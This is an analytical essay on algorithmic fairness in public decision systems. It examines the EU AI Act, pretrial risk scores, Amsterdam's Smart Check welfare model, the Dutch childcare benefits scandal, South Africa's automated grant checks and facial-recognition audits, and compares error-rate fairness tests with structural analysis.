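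The EU's AI Act classes many systems for hiring, credit scoring, welfare and policing as high-risk. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Public bodies, and companies that score people's credit, must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. Since February 2025, the Act has banned using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.

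The Act's fundamental rights assessment comes closest to what Kassam and Marino want, because organisations have to say which groups a system could harm and how. But the Act doesn't specify whether a system must satisfy separation or sufficiency, and it doesn't require anyone to reduce the disparities behind a score.

### Compared with a human decision

Defenders of algorithms have a strong objection to all these proposals. If a court rejects a risk tool, a judge will decide without it, and judges are biased too. Social reform may take decades, which is too long for people who are in jail now.

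In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimated that discrimination by judges accounted for about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and three colleagues simulated replacing the city's judges with an algorithm. It could have reduced missed court dates by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or reduced the number in jail by up to about 42% without increasing missed dates, while also reducing racial disparities. Researchers can also test a model for bias on thousands of invented cases, which they can't do with a judge.

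But a simulation in which everyone obeys the algorithm is a best case, because in practice judges see the score and then decide for themselves. Green reports that risk tools have not produced the expected increase in releases, largely because judges responded to the recommendations in punitive and racially biased ways. The tools have not reliably reduced crime either. The relevant comparison is therefore between a judge with a score and a judge without one, and the advantage of the score is much smaller there than in the simulation.

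Green's main reply is that the choice between a biased algorithm and a biased human is a false one, because a government can also change the policy. A legislature can end detention for minor charges, but a court that must decide now whether to consult a risk score can't, so it does have to choose between two flawed procedures.

His stronger claim is that risk tools make preventive detention look legitimate and so hinder better reforms. Whether this harm outweighs a tool's immediate benefit depends on how long the tool delays reform. Suppose a tool would spare 150 people a year from jail, and a reform five years away would spare 400 a year. If adopting the tool delays the reform by one year, the tool spares 900 people over those six years, compared with 400 if the court waits for the reform. The two options are equal if the delay is three years, and waiting is better if it is longer.

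Green doesn't estimate the delay, and a tool could also speed up reform. ProPublica's figures on COMPAS drew wide attention to pretrial decisions, and a judge's private reasoning would have left no comparable data to analyse. A court could limit the risk by adopting a tool for a fixed period and publishing how many people it detains from each group. If detentions hadn't fallen by the end, the court would have no good reason to renew the contract.

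## Deployed systems judged by both standards

In 2023 Amsterdam briefly tested a welfare model it had built to be fair, and dropped it when the results disappointed. Two other welfare systems, one Dutch and one South African, did far more damage. Of the four cases, facial analysis most strongly supports fixing the model.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read welfare applications and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening, so that investigators would bother fewer people and find more real errors. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, staff would check every application the model flagged,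 and a different employee would make the final decision.

Smart Check scored each application on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as features, such as postcodes, that could stand in for them. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of algorithm that lets staff see how it calculates a score.

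The city gave its code and test results to journalists, who published their analysis in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, part of a 2025 investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city had adopted neither separation nor sufficiency. It chose the "false positive share", which is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group, including those whose applications did need investigating. The aim was to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. For the original model, the figures were as follows (the base rates are calculated from the other rows):

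| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| FPR | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| PPV | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |

The pattern resembles that of COMPAS. Non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were much more likely to be flagged, yet a flag was slightly more reliable for them than for Dutch applicants. The city's measure, the false positive share, is also a weaker test than it looks because it equals (1 − p) × FPR and so depends on the base rate, p. If the city had cut the non-Dutch share to 13.7% with unchanged base rates, the model would still have flagged 34% of non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, compared with 26% of Dutch ones. The base rates came from investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were open to interpretation.

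In its first test, the city ran the model on 11 months of applications and had experts recheck those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch nationals were 30% more likely than Dutch nationals to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

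The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants whose cases had needed investigating, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among the others they did the reverse, so the model learned a weaker link between suspicion and the features common among non-Western applicants. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost vanished, but the gap in the reliability of flags grew. The model had already been wrongly flagging parents more often than other people, a bias the city had not checked for, and this gap grew too.

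In the summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating. Part of the reason is that more than half of its training cases had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have prevented the excess flags, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

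Chance may partly explain the gap. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher risk for women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged, compared with 80 men. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six even if the model treated both sexes alike. The pilot showed that the city could not call the model fair, but it was too small to establish a lasting bias against women.

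The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, had opposed the project long before this. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that city staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. The council's criticism led staff to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on everybody was disproportionate.

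The city could not have answered that objection by equalizing error rates. The objection also applies in part to the old process, in which caseworkers already read every application. Council member Anke van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with endless paperwork, officials' distrust of recipients and benefits that lagged behind the cost of living. Digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

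On a relational view, it was also a problem that the Participation Council could advise the city but couldn't stop the experiment. Even the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. The project manager thought the Participation Council would never have approved the pilot because its members were too emotional about the benefits system. That may be true, but people whose homes officials can visit unannounced have reason to feel strongly about that system.

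In November 2023 the official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot. He later said he could not have justified an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected, and has postponed a promised report on the subject several times. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as treating groups more equally than current practice.

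The statistical tests gave the city a clear reason to stop, but the corrected model had passed the city's chosen test before the pilot. Hilde Weerts, who studies fairness in machine learning, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really identify discrimination after it has occurred. If so, a pilot with real applicants is hard to avoid, and what happens to the applicants the model wrongly flags matters a great deal.

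### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amsterdam had been so careful partly because of a national disaster involving childcare benefits. The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of about 583,000 households, according to the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. From 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, used a "risk classification model" to score applications for likely errors and fraud. When the model selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefit and investigated them.

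Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model considered whether applicants had Dutch citizenship and gave higher scores to those who did not. The model also adjusted itself as it handled more cases. Officials received a score without being told what had produced it.

A list of the inputs would have revealed the problem, and a comparison of false positive rates by nationality probably would have too. A test for sufficiency might not have, because a model that uses nationality as an input can be well calibrated for each nationality. A developer who ran only that test might therefore have approved a model that treated foreign citizenship as a sign of fraud. Deleting the citizenship question might not have fixed the problem, since other features can carry the same information.

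But the law and the officials account for much of the harm, since a false flag alone can't explain why families lost their homes. Amnesty International describes parents who had forgotten a signature or paid part of their own contribution late. The authorities labelled them fraudsters and demanded large sums back at once. When parents asked which document was missing or wrong, officials refused to tell them. The tax authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, which gave them a reason to take as much as possible whether or not an accusation was correct.

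Officials also singled people out by nationality without using the model. Dutch News (2019) reported that a childminding agency had noticed a tax official keeping records on parents with dual nationality. The tax office also kept a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, for which the regulator later fined the finance ministry €3.7 million. The blacklist covered more people than the childcare families, according to Dutch News (2022).

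If the authorities had selected the same number of families by lottery, the investigations would have fallen more evenly across nationalities, but the rules would still have ruined people over small mistakes. If they had kept the model and softened the penalties, foreign parents would still have faced more investigations, but with much less at stake. Suppose a family had received €10,000 and was entitled to €9,700. It would owe €300 under a proportionate rule, but €10,000 under a rule that cancels the whole benefit. The model therefore mostly helps to explain which families suffered, and the rules explain how much they lost. So few families could defend themselves because officials stayed silent.

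The causes can only be roughly separated because they reinforced each other. The pressure to recover money made a long list of suspects useful, and harsh rules made almost any suspect look like a successful case. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. It also points out that the harsh policies more often affected people on low incomes, many of whom belonged to ethnic minorities. Even a model that ignored nationality would have been used alongside policies with that unequal effect.

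Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, by Pulitzer Center's count. Some families fell into debt or poverty, and the government resigned in January 2021. That year, the regulator fined the tax administration €2.75 million for using data on dual nationality in a way it called "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper" (IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*).

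The fine did not settle how the government should use such tools. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports the regulator's warning that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry into the scandal. In 2025 the regulator raised serious doubts about the tax office's selection algorithms. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) mentions a headline that more than 50 of them were illegal. The tax office considered this exaggerated because the regulator had only questioned whether they complied with the law. In December 2025, at the regulator's urgent request, the office submitted a plan for testing its selection tools. The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, assessed the plan in *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026).

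### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults of working age who had lost their livelihoods in the pandemic. It now pays 370 rand a month to people with little or no income. Under rules from April 2022, people could apply only online. Automated checks compared each applicant's details with government databases on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and civil status. Another check covered the applicant's bank account, and the agency refused the grant if more than 624 rand came in during a month. The system matched records and applied a limit, so it didn't need to predict anything.

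The High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) records the applicants' estimate, taken from a 2021 research report, that the checks wrongly rejected about 35% of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million of 13 million. The unemployment data were one to two years old, and many people had lost jobs since then. At the appeal, the applicants' lawyer put the figure at up to 33%. Both figures are estimates, but both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable.

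A comparison between groups could have missed this failure. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 eligible applicants, and the system wrongly refuses 350 in each. The rates of wrongful refusal are equal, which meets one of separation's two conditions, but 700 eligible people go without money for food. If the system instead refused 350 in one group and 300 in the other, the agency could pass the test by refusing 50 more eligible people in the second group. The complaint in court was that the state had denied people something it owed them, which would have been just as strong a complaint if every group had suffered equally.

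An audit of applications would also leave out people who couldn't apply. Suppose 1,000 people are eligible, 300 of them can't apply because they have no smartphone or internet access, and the system wrongly refuses 35% of the other 700. The audit would count only the 35% of eligible applicants who were refused, but 545 of the 1,000 eligible people, or about 55%, would not get the grant.

The court considered equality mainly by comparing the rules for different grants. Applicants for other grants could get help at an office, and the judge saw no good reason to deny this to applicants for the grant for the poorest people. He also held that the automated bank check violated the constitutional rights to equality and social assistance.

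The bank check treated every deposit as the applicant's own money, even a loan or cash she was holding for a relative. The welfare office made the same mistake when it counted a savings club's payout as income. The court ruled that income means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. Under that definition, money passing through an account would no longer count against her.

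Applicants could appeal the agency's decisions, but the rules barred them from submitting new evidence. The state's lawyers conceded that this process was too narrow. The applicants' lawyer says that people lodge about a million appeals a month and that 99% fail (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). This failure rate doesn't show whether the original decisions were right, because many people may appeal without being eligible and the appeal tribunal relied on information from the same databases.

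In a structural analysis, it also matters why the state kept using checks it knew were inaccurate. The court found that the government had budgeted for only 10.5 million people, though it estimated that more than 18.3 million were eligible. The court concluded that the barriers were meant to reduce the number of recipients and save money. Better data would not have solved that problem, because an accurate system would have approved millions of people the government had not budgeted for.

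Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) attributes the fall to the new digital process. But the same regulations also cut the income limit from 595 to 350 rand (a later settlement raised it to 624), so the automated checks can't explain the whole fall.

The state says that online applications and automated checks prevent fraud, and that staff could never process 15 million people a month by hand. The National Treasury argues that the country can't afford more and that elected politicians should decide how to spend limited money. It estimated that the wider changes would cost up to 109 billion rand a year according to Roberts, or 139 billion according to *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The Treasury's argument is a reason for courts to be cautious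 about setting the size of the grant, but it doesn't justify telling eligible people that they are ineligible. If the state can't pay everyone, it could say so openly and defend its choice of whom to pay first.

In January 2025 the High Court declared that the online-only rule, the database and bank checks, and the ban on new evidence were unconstitutional, and told the government to plan increases in the grant and the income limit. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. A research body, the Global Center on AI Governance, argued there that people refused by an automated system need individual reasons they can understand. The court had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028.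 A policy to replace it with permanent income support is on hold until the court rules.

### Gender Shades and facial recognition

Buolamwini and Gebru's audit, *Gender Shades* (2018), covered commercial software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and classified each face by skin type. They then tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a few months later and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019):

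| Error rate | Lighter-skinned men, first audit | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |

The overall error rates in the first audit, between 6% and 12%, concealed most of the problem, which emerged from comparing the four combinations of sex and skin type. All three companies then released better versions. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's product got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong 31% of the time, and Kairos's did so 23% of the time. This suggests that public criticism pushed the first three companies to improve, although the companies also differed in other ways.

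Guessing a person's sex is a different task from recognising who she is, which is what police usually want to do. The most dangerous error in recognition is a false match between two people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms in 2019 and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others. In one-to-one comparisons, false match rates were generally highest for African and East Asian faces and lowest for Eastern European ones. The most accurate algorithms had much smaller gaps between groups, so large gaps are not inevitable.

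Official tests have since found large racial gaps in the error rates of software that police use. In December 2025 the British government published the National Physical Laboratory's results for the system that police use to search custody photographs. At one setting, when the person was not in the database, the system returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women the rate was 9.9%. Police leaders had earlier raised the threshold for a match to reduce the bias, which cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. After forces complained about losing leads, police leaders reversed the decision, even though the audit had found the bias.

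Critics of police surveillance doubt that closing the accuracy gap between races would be enough. In 2017 the programmer Nabil Hassein argued against making facial recognition work better on Black faces, because police would use it against Black people. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 faces a month in a poor, mostly Black district and 20,000 in a rich, mostly white one, and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in 10,000 in each. Police then stop ten innocent people in the first district and two in the second, although the error rates are equal. If a new version halves the errors and police respond by scanning twice as many faces in the first district, they will still stop ten innocent people. They will also find twice as many people with unpaid fines or old warrants, and each of these would count as a correct match in an accuracy test.

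Accuracy still matters to people whom the software could misidentify. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family after the software falsely matched him to footage of a shoplifter. A better algorithm might have prevented the arrest, as might a rule against arresting people on the basis of a match alone, which the city agreed to in 2024. Hassein's argument is strongest against mass scanning of particular districts. It is weaker against uses that people choose, such as unlocking their own phones, where errors only inconvenience people the software recognizes poorly.

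Some companies withdrew the products instead of improving them further. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020. *Gender Shades* had measured how accurately the software classified women, but by 2022 Microsoft had decided that customers shouldn't use its software to classify people by sex, and it began to retire the feature that did this.

### How much four cases can prove

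| Failure | Comparing error rates between groups | Structural or relational analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Check's new bias in the pilot | Caught it | Warned of bias, but not of its direction |
| Caseworkers' bias in Amsterdam | Caught it | Suspected discrimination, but couldn't measure it |
| Higher fraud scores for non-Dutch parents | Would probably have caught it | Would have caught it |
| Ruinous penalties for small mistakes | Missed it | Caught it |
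| Wrongful refusals in South Africa | Could have missed them | Caught them, with the help of an error rate |
| Misclassified darker-skinned women | Caught it | Could suspect it, but not measure it |
| Accurate recognition aimed at the same groups | Missed it | Caught it |

The table may make structural analysis look better than it deserves. Hindsight makes it easy to find unequal power behind any system that went wrong. A fairer test would use warnings people wrote in advance, such as the Participation Council's letter. But that letter is only one correct warning, and critics have presumably also warned about systems that later worked well.

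The cases are also unusual because they became public, through a lawsuit, a political scandal, a published audit and a city's willingness to hand over its code. Systems that work without incident rarely attract this attention, and neither do harmful ones whose owners keep their records secret. Three of the four cases, including two from the Netherlands, concern welfare, so they are a poor guide to lending or hiring.

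A few cases can still refute a general claim. South Africa's grant system shows that equal error rates would not make a system just, and *Gender Shades* shows that narrow measurement can lead to real improvements. These cases can't show how often either happens. To find out, researchers could take a random sample of systems from a public register like the one that lists Smart Check, record what each kind of analysis predicts for every system, and check a few years later which predictions came true.
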